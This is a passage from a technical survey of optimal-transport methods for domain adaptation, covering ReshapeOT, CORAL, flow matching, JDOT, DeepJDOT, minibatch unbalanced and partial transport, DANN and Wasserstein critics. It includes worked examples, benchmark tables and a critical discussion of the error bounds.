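| Exact transport | 15.01% | 49.48% |
| Entropic transport, ε = 0.01 | 8.22% | 49.14% |
| Entropic transport, ε = 0.05 | 0.03% | 36.45% |
| Entropic transport, ε = 0.1 | 0.94% | 27.37% |
| With Laplacian term | 10.16% | 51.30% |
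| ReshapeOT, kernel version | 0.16% | 6.15% |

ReshapeOT is far better at 90°, but the comparison is uneven. If the labels move with the points, each known pair also reveals the label of a target point, so ReshapeOT had the equivalent of 40 target labels and the other methods had none. Its settings were also the ones that performed best in a search on the same problem. ReshapeOT depends heavily on the quality of the pairs. When Naumann and colleagues shuffled the known pairs, its error at 40° rose to 36%, more than twice that of exact transport.

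At 40°, plain entropic transport did just as well without any pairs, provided ε was 0.05. Naumann and colleagues explain that smoothing loses the exact matches but averages out the shortcuts, which preserves the general direction of the rotation. The smoothing that shrinks the moved points can therefore also make their labels more accurate.

Known pairs are easier to justify when someone has tracked individuals. In another test, Naumann and colleagues matched the positions of migrating birds in consecutive weeks of autumn. Ordinary transport matched many birds to positions farther east or west. Given the routes of just four tracked birds, ReshapeOT produced mainly north–south movement.

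### Digits, faces and objects

The 2015 experiments also covered images. Courty and colleagues adapted between two collections of handwritten digits, USPS and MNIST, and between four head poses in pictures of 68 people. For objects, they used the Office-Caltech data, which show ten kinds of object in images from an online shop, a webcam, a higher-quality camera and a general image collection.

They described each object image by either SURF features, which summarize local patterns, or the activations of a neural network trained on a large image collection. The classifier gave each target image the label of its nearest moved source image. The table shows the average accuracy over all pairs of domains. The main competing method, joint distribution adaptation (JDA), projects both domains into a shared space and uses its current predictions of the target labels to align the classes.

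| Method | Digits | Faces | Objects, SURF | Objects, deep features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.7% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.2% |
| JDA | 57.3% | 56.7% | 44.3% | 86.7% |
| Exact transport | 50.0% | 50.5% | 36.7% | – |
| Entropic transport | 59.2% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 83.6% |
| With Laplacian term | 61.1% | 56.1% | 43.2% | – |
| With group lasso | 63.9% | 55.9% | 47.7% | 88.2% |

The group lasso gave large gains over no adaptation, but much smaller ones over JDA. On faces, JDA was slightly better on average and did better on 7 of the 12 pairs. Courty and colleagues suggest that JDA's use of predicted target labels helps when there are many classes.

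Transport also improved accuracy less when the features were better. The deep features in the table come from the network's sixth layer. With features from the seventh, accuracy was already 75.9% without adaptation, and transport with the group lasso raised it to 88.1%, almost the same as with the sixth-layer features.

Adaptation sometimes makes a model worse, which is called negative transfer, and the averages don't show these cases. Exact transport lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 49.3% when adapting from MNIST to USPS. With seventh-layer features, the group lasso lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 91.4% when adapting from the webcam to the better camera. When a classifier already works almost perfectly on the target, moving its training data can improve it only slightly and can make it worse.

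All these figures depend on target labels. For each method, including the competing methods, Courty and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set from the target, then measured accuracy on the remaining target images. This makes the comparison between methods reasonably fair, but someone without target labels could not choose the settings this way. The choice matters because the search for ε and η covered values from 0.001 to 1,000, and a large enough ε moves every training point to the same place.

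### A linear map in closed form

If both domains are Gaussian, we can calculate the least-cost map for squared distance without computing a plan. Let mₛ and mₜ be the means and Σₛ and Σₜ the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The map is

T(x) = mₜ + A(x − mₛ), with A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2).

In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, show that the formula gives the least-cost map between any two distributions with finite variance, Gaussian or not, if the true transformation is affine with a symmetric positive definite matrix, as in the 2015 theorem. Unlike that theorem, this result doesn't require the target sample to consist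 of images of the source sample. For the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2], the formula gives x + 1.

Restricting the map to be linear makes it much easier to estimate. With n samples in d dimensions, the error of a general transport map can fall as slowly as n^(−1/d), whereas Flamary and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for the linear map. They also prove that, even without target labels, the target error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of samples grows. The earlier bound for covariate shift, L × W₁, grows with the distance between the domains, but this guarantee depends only on how well we estimate the map. It assumes that the labels move with the inputs and that the true map is linear.

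One experiment used sharp images of handwritten digits as the source and blurred ones as the target, so both assumptions held by construction. Estimating a general linear map on the 784 pixels took about 1,000 images from each domain. With the map restricted to filters that treat all parts of the image alike, ten images were enough for a surprisingly good estimate. Once the target images were unblurred, a network trained on sharp digits soon matched one trained on labelled blurred digits.

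A similar linear map appeared in 2015 under the name CORAL, short for correlation alignment. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, first remove the correlations between the source features and then add those of the target. For features with mean zero, the map is

T(x) = Σₜ^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2) x.

Sun and colleagues add 1 to the diagonal of each covariance matrix for stability. The procedure takes four lines of code, and with 4,096 features it ran in under a minute on a laptop.

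Without that added constant, CORAL and the transport map both give the source exactly the target's covariance. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (Mroueh, 2019) shows that CORAL's formula, which people also use to transfer style between images, is the optimal transport map only when the two covariance matrices commute. This means that the two distributions share a set of perpendicular principal axes.

Every linear map that turns Σₛ into Σₜ has the form Σₜ^(1/2) Q Σₛ^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation or reflection. CORAL sets Q to the identity, and optimal transport chooses the Q with the lowest transport cost. For Gaussian data, all these maps reproduce the target distribution exactly.

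For example, the source could be a Gaussian centred at zero, with variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and the target could be the same Gaussian rotated by 45°.

| Map | Where it sends the point (2, 0) | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | (1.55, 0.66) | 0.94 |
| CORAL | (1.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| True rotation | (1.41, 1.41) | 2.93 |

All three maps produce the same target distribution, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not show that the bottom row is correct. Optimal transport and CORAL send the point to nearly the same wrong place.

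### Moving points outside the sample

A classifier trained on the moved points can label new target inputs directly. Barycentric mapping, however, can move only the source points in the transport plan, which is a problem when the source is too large for a full plan. *VisDA-C*, a benchmark for adapting from synthetic to real images, has 152,397 source images and 55,388 target images, so a full plan would have 8.4 billion entries and take up about 68 gigabytes in double precision. *Minkowski-Type Wasserstein Metrics and Barycenters for Location-Scale Mixtures* (2026) gives 270 gigabytes, which appears to be the size in gigabits at single precision. The paper avoids the full plan by grouping the points into clusters and matching the clusters.

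Another solution is to fit a function that can move any point. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues describe linear, kernel and neural versions. Seguy, Damodaran and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation*, learn a regularized plan with a method suited to very large samples, then train a neural network to map source points according to that plan. Such networks may fail to converge to the true map, according to *Learning representations that are closed-form Monge mapping optimal* (2023), which instead learns features in which an affine map is nearly optimal.

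Recent work often uses flows, which move points gradually. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, explain a common way to train them, called flow matching:

1. Draw a source point x₀, a target point x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the position (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, which lies on the straight line between them.
3. Train a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from this position and t.
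4. To move a new source point, start there at t = 0 and follow the predicted velocities until t = 1.

If the network learns the velocities accurately, the moved points follow the target distribution, which barycentric mapping doesn't guarantee. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the 2015 mapping step with such a flow because that step doesn't scale well. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) found in a small artificial example that flows based on an estimate of the target's density mostly scattered the points around the target. The paper therefore computes the velocities directly from the samples.

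A flow can also run from target to source. *FlowEO* (2025) converts satellite images from a new domain into images that resemble the source, so that an existing model can classify them without retraining. The flow must preserve whatever in the image determines the label, and matching the two distributions doesn't guarantee this.

Flows still need the assumption about labels. Since the velocity depends only on position and time, the paths of two points can't cross. In one dimension this keeps the points in order, so a flow that carries the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to the one on [1, 2] must move each point x to x + 1. This is also the least-cost map, so both give the wrong labels in the same cases. *Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality* (2026) notes that a more accurate transport map does not directly guarantee higher target accuracy,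 although accuracy did improve in its tests.

### Training on the plan instead of moving points

*Beyond Mapping* (Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Slimani, 2026) treats an entropic plan as a network instead of using barycentric mapping. The mass Pᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between source point i and target point j. Spectral embedding then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give every point a few new coordinates, which are similar for strongly linked points. A classifier trained on the labelled points' coordinates can then label the target points. The blur in the entropic plan helps here, because it links each source point to a whole cluster of target points.

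Sad Saoud and colleagues tested the method with several source domains, which they first combined into an average distribution. The results varied widely.

| Task | No adaptation | Spectral embedding | Best other adaptation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music or speech, with background noise | 68.2% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Ten music genres, with background noise | 40.1% | 59.0% | 82.1% |
| Faults in electrical cables | 37.3% | 62.1% | 36.1% |

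On the cable data, every other adaptation method did worse than no adaptation. On the music genres, the best method used the source labels to compute its plan, as the group lasso does, while the spectral method did not use them. Sad Saoud and colleagues attribute the spectral method's weaker result to links between different genres, which are more likely when there are many classes. The method still relies on the plan to link points with the same label, so it would fail on the reversed sensor as the mapping does. It also can't yet place new points, so classifying a target example outside the original sample requires recomputing the plan and the coordinates.

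## Matching inputs and labels together

Transport mapping computes its plan before it trains the classifier, so the classifier's predictions can't influence which points the plan matches. *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) proposed finding the plan and the classifier together. Its method, joint distribution optimal transport (JDOT), matches source inputs and their labels with target inputs and their predicted labels.

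### The joint cost and the algorithm

Matching a source point xₛ that has label yₛ with a target point xₜ costs

α d(xₛ, xₜ) + L(yₛ, f(xₜ)).

Here d is the squared distance, L is a loss function, and f(xₜ) is the model's own prediction, which stands in for the missing target label. The number α sets how much distance counts relative to disagreement about the label. JDOT looks for the model f and the plan P that minimize

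Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ [α d(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) + L(yᵢ, f(x′ⱼ))],

plus a penalty on the complexity of f. As in ordinary transport, the plan has to use all the mass in both domains. The algorithm improves the plan and the model in turn:

1. Start with a model f, such as one trained on the source.
2. Keep f fixed and solve an ordinary transport problem with the joint costs.
3. Keep the plan fixed and refit f on the target inputs, using the source labels that the plan sends to them.
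4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

With squared loss, step 3 gives each target point the weighted average of the source labels matched to it. If two thirds of its mass comes from ill patients (label 1) and one third from healthy ones (label 0), its training label is 0.67. Barycentric mapping averages inputs instead of labels, so, unlike JDOT, it doesn't always train on real target inputs.

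Neither step can raise the total cost, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best. In tests on three pairs of image domains, more than half of the final gain in accuracy came in the first round, and accuracy settled after about ten rounds.

### How α and the first prediction decide the result

In an invented example, two hospitals record the same two measurements for each patient. The source hospital has a healthy patient at (0, 0) and an ill one at (4, 1). The target hospital has two patients without diagnoses, R at (0, 1) and S at (4, 0).

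Either measurement alone separates the two source patients. Suppose the first model uses only the second measurement and predicts illness when it is above 0.5, so it predicts that R is ill and S is healthy. Let L be 1 when the label and the prediction disagree and 0 otherwise. Matching each source patient with the nearest target patient has an average cost of α + 1, because both matches have a squared distance of 1 and a label that disagrees with the prediction. Matching by predicted label has an average cost of 16α.

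| α | Cost of matching by distance | Cost of matching by prediction | Labels after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.16 | R ill, S healthy |
| 1/16 | 1.06 | 1.00 | R ill, S healthy |
| 1 | 2.00 | 16.00 | R healthy, S ill |

When α is below 1/15, the plan follows the predictions. Refitting then returns the same labels, so the next plan is also the same. If R is healthy and S is ill, the first prediction was wrong and the algorithm never corrects it. Yet for every positive α, there is a solution with a lower total cost, equal to α, which matches by distance and uses a model based on the first measurement. When α is small, the algorithm can't reach this solution because it would have to change the plan and the model at the same time.

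The middle row uses the default recommended by Courty and colleagues, 1 divided by the largest squared distance between a source point and a target point. The longest possible move then has a cost of 1, the same as one disagreement. So if the predicted classes occur in the same proportions as the source classes, a plan that contradicts every prediction can never have a lower total cost than one that follows them all.

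A larger α is not always safer. If the second measurement is the one that indicates illness at the target hospital, the first model was right, and matching by distance gives both patients the wrong label.

If f can fit any labels and the plan is one-to-one, the plan that minimises distance alone always has the lowest total cost, with f fitted to the labels that plan transfers. The label term can then improve on plain transport only through the starting model. If f is less flexible, the label term also favours plans whose labels f can fit.

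In an artificial problem with three classes and a rotation of 45°, Courty and colleagues compared six values of α. Accuracy fell at 0.1, improved most between 0.5 and 10, and improved less at 50 and 100, where distance dominates as in plain transport.

JDOT also can't resolve the ambiguity in the earlier sensor example, in which source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The source classifier predicts label 1 for the whole target, so every plan has the same average disagreement, and only the distances between inputs determine which plan is best. JDOT therefore puts the boundary at 1.5, as plain transport does, and is right or wrong in the same cases.

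### What the error bound leaves open

Courty and colleagues prove a bound on the target risk of any model f:

Rₜ[f] ≤ W₁ + sampling error + Rₛ[f*] + Rₜ[f*] + k M φ(λ), with α = kλ.

Here W₁ is the total matching cost under the best plan for f. The rule f* is the one with the lowest joint error among those that meet a condition called probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. The constant k limits how fast the loss changes with the label, and M is the largest possible difference between two values of f*. The condition is that, for pairs of points matched by the plan,

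P( |f*(xₛ) − f*(xₜ)| > λ d(xₛ, xₜ) ) ≤ φ(λ).

This means that matched points close to each other rarely have different labels under f*, and φ(λ) limits how often they do.

| Term | What it measures | Can we check it without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | How well the labelled source matches the target with its predicted labels | Yes |
| Sampling error | How far the samples may be from the true distributions | Partly, since its constants are hard to know |
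| Rₛ[f*] + Rₜ[f*] | Whether a single rule can be accurate in both domains | No |
| k M φ(λ) | How often the plan matches nearby points that have different labels | No |

In the sensor example, JDOT moves every point by 1 and ends with no label disagreement, so W₁ equals α whatever the true labels are. If the sensor adds 1, some rule is nearly right in both domains and gives matched points the same label, so the last three terms can be close to zero. If the sensor reads 2 − x, some rule is also nearly right in both domains, but it gives almost every matched pair different labels, so φ(λ) is close to 1 for λ below 1. The bound accounts for JDOT's 100% error only through the φ(λ) term, which depends on the missing labels.

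The sampling term, as written, also shrinks too quickly. It shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size, but the error of an estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks much more slowly when there are many input variables. The theorem that Courty and colleagues use for this step covers only deviations above a certain size, and with d input variables that size shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/(d+2)).

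### JDOT's first experiments

On the Office-Caltech images, Courty and colleagues used a linear support vector machine on features from a pretrained network. They chose settings by reverse validation, which trains a second model on the target data with predicted labels and tests it on the source data. This method needs no true target labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over 12 pairs |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.9% |
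| Entropic transport mapping | 86.0% |
| Class-regularized transport mapping | 87.0% |
| JDOT | 89.0% |

The difference between JDOT and class-regularized mapping is not statistically significant (p = 0.86). JDOT was better on five pairs, worse on six and equal on one. Its mean is higher because it led by 8 to 13 points on three pairs. On one of these three, mapping had lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 76.4%. JDOT did slightly worse than no adaptation on one pair. In the 2015 mapping experiments, a nearest-neighbour classifier on features from the same network layer reached only 65.2% without adaptation, so the choice of classifier may matter more here than the adaptation method.

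In another test, a small network trained on Amazon reviews of one kind of product had to predict whether reviews of another kind were positive. Averaged over 12 pairs of product types, accuracy was 75.9% without adaptation and 78.7% with JDOT. A competing method that trains the network to make the two domains indistinguishable reached 76.3%. JDOT used its default α, without tuning.

JDOT's largest gains were in locating a device in a hallway from Wi-Fi signal strength. When source and target data came from different devices, more than 98% of its predictions were within six metres of the true location in all three tests, at least ten points ahead of every competitor. The competitors' settings were tuned with some target labels, while JDOT again used its default. When the data came from the same device at different times, predictions had to be within three metres to count as correct, and JDOT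 was best in only one of three tests.

### DeepJDOT

JDOT needs a plan for the whole dataset, which is impractical for large collections of images, and it measures distances between inputs. For raw images these are distances between pixels, which say little about what the images show. Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, addressed both problems with a neural network that learns features g(x) and classifies them with f. It trains on small random batches in two steps:

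1. Keep the network fixed and find the exact transport plan between a source batch and a target batch, using the cost α‖g(xₛ) − g(xₜ)‖² + λₜ L(yₛ, f(g(xₜ))).
2. Keep that plan fixed and update the network to lower the matching cost and the ordinary classification loss on the source batch. Then draw new batches.

Training therefore changes the distances as well as the predictions. The table shows accuracy on four digit-recognition tasks. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and MNIST-M contains MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds.

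| Task | No adaptation | Batch JDOT on pixels | DeepJDOT | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| USPS to MNIST | 59.6% | 90.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.7% | 67.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 60.8% | 66.7% | 92.4% | 96.8% |

Learned features made the biggest difference where the source and target images looked least alike. Removing the label term from the matching cost lowered accuracy on MNIST-M from 92.4% to 82.3%. Keeping the label term but removing the source classification loss lowered it further, to 73.6%. Damodaran and colleagues suggest that without the source loss, the network overfits to wrong labels passed on by the transport plan, much as JDOT can reinforce a wrong prediction. The source loss limits this because its labels are correct.

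On VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, mean accuracy over twelve classes rose from 28.0% to 66.9%, but accuracy on cars fell from 94.7% to 87.3%. For the digit tasks, the paper describes the values of α and λₜ only as "fixed experimentally" and doesn't state whether target labels were used to choose them.

### Why small batches force wrong matches

A plan that uses all the mass in both batches can match every point to one of the same class only if the batches have the same class proportions. Suppose the source batch has five cats and five dogs, and the target batch has seven cats and three dogs. The plan must match at least two source dogs to target cats, however good the features are.

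Even with a perfect model, random sampling sends some mass to the wrong class, and we can calculate how much on average. The figures below assume that all classes are equally common in the target and that every source batch contains the same number of examples from each class.

| Classes | Batch size | Mass forced onto the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 4% |
| 10 | 500 | 5% |
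| 65 | 3,250 | 6% |
| 65 | 65 | 37% |

DeepJDOT used batches of 500 for the ten digits and 3,250 for Office-Home, which has 65 image categories. If a batch had only 65 images from each domain, a typical target batch would be missing more than a third of the categories, and any source images in those categories would have to be matched to target images from other categories.

Averaging over more batches doesn't help, because the wrong matches remain in the average. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues point out that the average batch distance is positive even between two identical distributions. Damodaran and colleagues recognized that batches can match points that the full transport plan would not, but thought this might help by spreading mass among neighbouring points.

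Fatras, Séjourné and colleagues (2021), in *Unbalanced minibatch Optimal Transport; applications to Domain Adaptation*, found that while they trained DeepJDOT to adapt from USPS to MNIST, on average about 7% of the matched mass joined images of different digits. Their batches had 500 images, so sampling alone could explain about 5 of those 7 percentage points.

### Unbalanced and partial batches

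Fatras and colleagues kept DeepJDOT's cost but replaced ordinary transport with unbalanced transport, which can leave part of the mass in high-cost matches unmatched. In the earlier example with one source point and one target point, the Kullback–Leibler penalty results in a matched mass of exp(−C/2τ) when the cost is C. With τ = 0.5, the value they used for Office-Home, a match that costs 0.05 keeps 95% of its mass and one that costs 2.5 keeps 8%.

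This method, called JUMBOT, reduced the share of matched mass that linked different digits from 7% to 0.7%. Smaller batches lowered DeepJDOT's accuracy by 4 to 6 points on two digit-classification tasks but hardly affected JUMBOT's. On Office-Home, with batches of 65, accuracy was 46.1% without adaptation, 63.5% with DeepJDOT and 70.0% with JUMBOT.

Those scores come from the end of training, because choosing an earlier version of the network by its target accuracy would require target labels. If we choose the version that way anyway, DeepJDOT rises to 66.6% and JUMBOT only to 70.1%, so about half of JUMBOT's advantage comes from its accuracy falling less late in training.

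In *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used partial transport instead, which matches only a fraction s of the mass. In their example, five source points stand in a column at heights 1 to 5, and five target points stand beside them at the same heights. Optimal transport over all ten points matches equal heights. But if the source batch contains heights 1, 2 and 3 and the target batch contains 3, 4 and 5, full matching within the batch gets all three pairs wrong. With s = 1/3, the optimal plan correctly matches the two points at height 3. With s = 2/3, it wrongly sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, so the choice of s matters a lot.

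One advantage of s over τ is that s has no units. If the network doubles all its features, partial transport gives the same plan with the same s, but unbalanced transport needs a new τ. Nguyen and colleagues compared the versions on several benchmarks. In the last column, the computer finds the plan for a larger batch in main memory, then trains the network on small pieces of that batch.

| Benchmark | Full (DeepJDOT) | Unbalanced (JUMBOT) | Partial | Partial, larger batches |
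|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three tasks | 92.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | – |
| Office-Home | 64.6% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| VisDA | 62.4% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Office-Home, only 25 of 65 categories in the target | 62.1% | 76.0% | 78.0% | – |

Relaxing the constraints helps far more than choosing one relaxed version over the other. Larger batches also raised the accuracy of full matching on VisDA from 62.4% to 69.1%, which supports the explanation that small batches cause much of the damage. These scores come from the version of the network with the highest target accuracy, so they are probably higher than someone would get without target labels.

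The best s was between 0.8 and 0.9 for digits, 0.75 for VisDA and between 0.5 and 0.7 for Office-Home. The range for Office-Home includes the 63% of mass that a batch of 65 can match correctly in the calculation above. Nguyen and colleagues found these values by comparing target accuracy. We could instead use the batch size and the number of classes to estimate how much mass cannot be matched correctly because of sampling, but this would miss any real difference in class proportions between the domains.

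A difference in class proportions between source and target can make full matching harmful, even with a complete plan. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* tested this by resampling a two-class set of portraits so that the target had only one class. Full transport lowered the classifier's accuracy, and the unbalanced version was more robust.

Both repairs still use the model's predictions to compute the transport cost of each match. If the model confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the correct match gets a high cost and may lose its mass, while the wrong match gets a low one.

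### Later versions

*Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization* (2022) combines transport with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. According to the paper, unbalanced transport reduces bad matches but adds another setting to choose.

*Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) addresses target data that lack some of the source classes. It found that matching by squared distances between the model's predictions could still pair target points with these absent classes, so it adds a cost for matches between different classes. This cost also depends on predicted labels for the target.

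A few true target labels could remove this circularity. *Conformal Risk Minimization for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport* (2026) combines a small labelled target sample with transport-based labels for the rest of the target data. It aims to produce conformal predictions, which are sets of possible labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Researchers still use DeepJDOT as a comparison method. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) tested it alongside six other methods on networks that learn from simulated radiation spectra and must identify isotopes in new spectra. Two approaches that align the features of the two domains without matching labels gave the most consistent gains. One of them raised a network's accuracy on measured spectra from 75.4% to 90.4%.

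## Training a network to give both domains the same features

JDOT and DeepJDOT use predicted labels to match source and target points. An older approach trains a network to produce features that have the same distribution in both domains, without matching individual points, in the hope that a classifier trained on the source features will also work on the target. Training requires a measure of how far apart the two sets of features are, and the best-known methods use a second network to provide it.

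### A classifier that tells the domains apart

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method known as DANN. It has three parts. A feature network turns an input x into features g(x), a label classifier f predicts the class from those features, and a domain classifier guesses whether the features came from the source or the target. The domain classifier learns to guess well. The feature network learns to make it guess badly while still giving the label classifier what it needs, so g and f together

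minimize (classification loss on the source) − λ × (loss of the domain classifier).

A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier lets all three parts train in a single pass. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ, so the features are updated in a direction that makes the domain classifier worse. Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's early predictions are mostly noise.

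The table shows their results on images of digits and traffic signs.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These gains are more credible than many in this field because Ganin and colleagues used a fixed schedule for λ instead of searching for the best one. On the Amazon reviews, where they chose the settings by reverse validation, average accuracy over twelve pairs of product types rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

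### A critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance

If a domain classifier separates the source and target features perfectly, its loss hardly changes when the two sets move closer together, so the feature network gets almost no gradient for aligning them. The Wasserstein distance W₁ still decreases as the sets move closer, even when they don't overlap.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, therefore replaced the domain classifier with a critic. The critic is a network φ that gives each feature vector a score. It approximates the best 1-Lipschitz function in the dual formula for W₁, so the difference between its average scores in the two domains estimates the distance between their features. Without the Lipschitz limit, the critic could make the difference as large as it liked by multiplying its scores by a thousand.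 Shen and colleagues enforce the limit approximately, with a gradient penalty

(‖∇φ(z)‖ − 1)²,

which they apply at source features, at target features and at random points on the straight lines between them. The penalty pulls the slope towards exactly 1 because the best critic has that slope along the lines on which an optimal plan moves mass.

Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target examples, and compute their features.
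2. Keep the features fixed and update the critic five times, to raise the difference between its average scores minus ten times the gradient penalty.
3. Update the label classifier to lower its loss on the source examples.
4. Update the feature network to lower the sum of that loss and the critic's estimate of W₁, with a chosen weight on the estimate. The penalty plays no part in this step.

The label classifier can then be used on target features. The method doesn't compute a transport plan, so it avoids the large cost table, but it doesn't identify which source point corresponds to which target point. The critic's estimate is approximate. It tends to be too low if five updates are too few to find the best φ, and it can be too high if the slope exceeds 1 at points the penalty didn't cover.

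Shen and colleagues compared the critic with DANN and with two methods that need no second network: maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which matches averages of many features as kernel mean matching does, and Deep CORAL, which matches covariances during training.

| Method | Amazon reviews, 12 pairs | Office-Caltech images, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| DANN | 80.7% | 87.7% |
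| MMD | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| Deep CORAL | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Wasserstein critic | 82.4% | 92.7% |

The critic beats DANN on both sets, but its lead over the best simpler method is only 0.3 points on the reviews and 0.7 on the images. One of the image domains has 157 pictures, so a single picture changes the score there by 0.6 points. Shen and colleagues also searched over each method's settings and reported its best result, which can't be identified without target labels. This may partly explain why DANN gains 2.9 points on the Amazon reviews in their tests but gained 0.2 in its own paper, though the networks were also different.

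### The error bound behind the method

Both methods rely on a type of theorem that Ben-David and colleagues first proved in the 2000s:

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the input distributions + joint error.

The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. The divergence in the original theorem measures how well models of a given class can separate the domains, and DANN's domain classifier approximates it. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) proves a version with W₁ in place of this divergence, for models and costs defined by a kernel. Shen and colleagues gave a short proof of a W₁ version for Lipschitz models.

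We assume that every model h in the class outputs a number between 0 and 1, and that this output changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. R[h, h′] is the average of |h(x) − h′(x)|, which measures how much two models disagree.

1. Over a distance d, each of the two models changes by at most Kd. Their disagreement therefore changes by at most 2Kd, which makes it a 2K-Lipschitz function.
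2. By the dual formula, the average of a 2K-Lipschitz function can't differ between the domains by more than 2K W₁. So Rₜ[h, h′] ≤ Rₛ[h, h′] + 2K W₁.
3. Let h* be the model with the lowest joint error J = Rₛ[h*] + Rₜ[h*]. The triangle inequality gives Rₜ[h] ≤ Rₜ[h*] + Rₜ[h, h*].
4. Apply step 2 to the last term, then the triangle inequality again in the source: Rₛ[h, h*] ≤ Rₛ[h] + Rₛ[h*].

Together these give

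Rₜ[h] ≤ Rₛ[h] + 2K W₁ + J.

Shen and colleagues assume that both domains have the same labelling rule, but no step of the proof uses this assumption. If the rules differ, the difference shows up in J.

In feature alignment, the bound applies to the features, so K measures how steep the label classifier is and W₁ measures the distance between the two sets of features. If the network multiplies every feature by 0.1, W₁ falls to a tenth, although the domains are no better aligned. The label classifier must then be ten times as steep to make the same predictions, so K rises tenfold and the product stays the same. A low value from the critic is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless something limits K. Shen and colleagues expect the usual regularization of the network's weights to limit it.

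The bigger problem is the joint error J. With the features g fixed, the only available models have the form f(g(x)), a subset of those the whole network could represent. Johansson and colleagues point out that the joint error given the features, J(g), can therefore never be lower than the original J and may rise as the features change. In the extreme case where a network gives every input the same features, W₁ is zero, but no classifier can tell the classes apart.

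That network would also have a high source error, so training would reject it. But training can't detect a rise in J(g) that leaves the source error low, because J(g) depends on the target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists the published bounds and marks those with a term that can't be estimated. Every listed bound that uses a Wasserstein distance has such a term.

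Accuracy can also improve while the divergence grows. Ganin and colleagues trained domain classifiers on features from a method called mSDA, which learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. The domains were easier to tell apart in these features than in the raw word counts, yet a linear classifier averaged 80.2% accuracy with the mSDA features and 76.0% with the raw counts. This shows that the divergence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only an upper limit on the error.

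### A perfect alignment that swaps the classes

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where J(g) rises from 0, its lowest possible value, to 1. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A model that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 is always right in both domains, so J = 0.

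Now take the feature map

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

The feature map makes both domains uniform on [0, 1], so every measure of divergence between them is zero. In the source, the label is 1 when the feature is above ½, but in the target it is 1 when the feature is below ½. Any prediction a classifier makes from a feature is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two domains always add up to 1.

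| The classifier predicts 1 when the feature is | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Above 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
| Anything | 50% | 50% |
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

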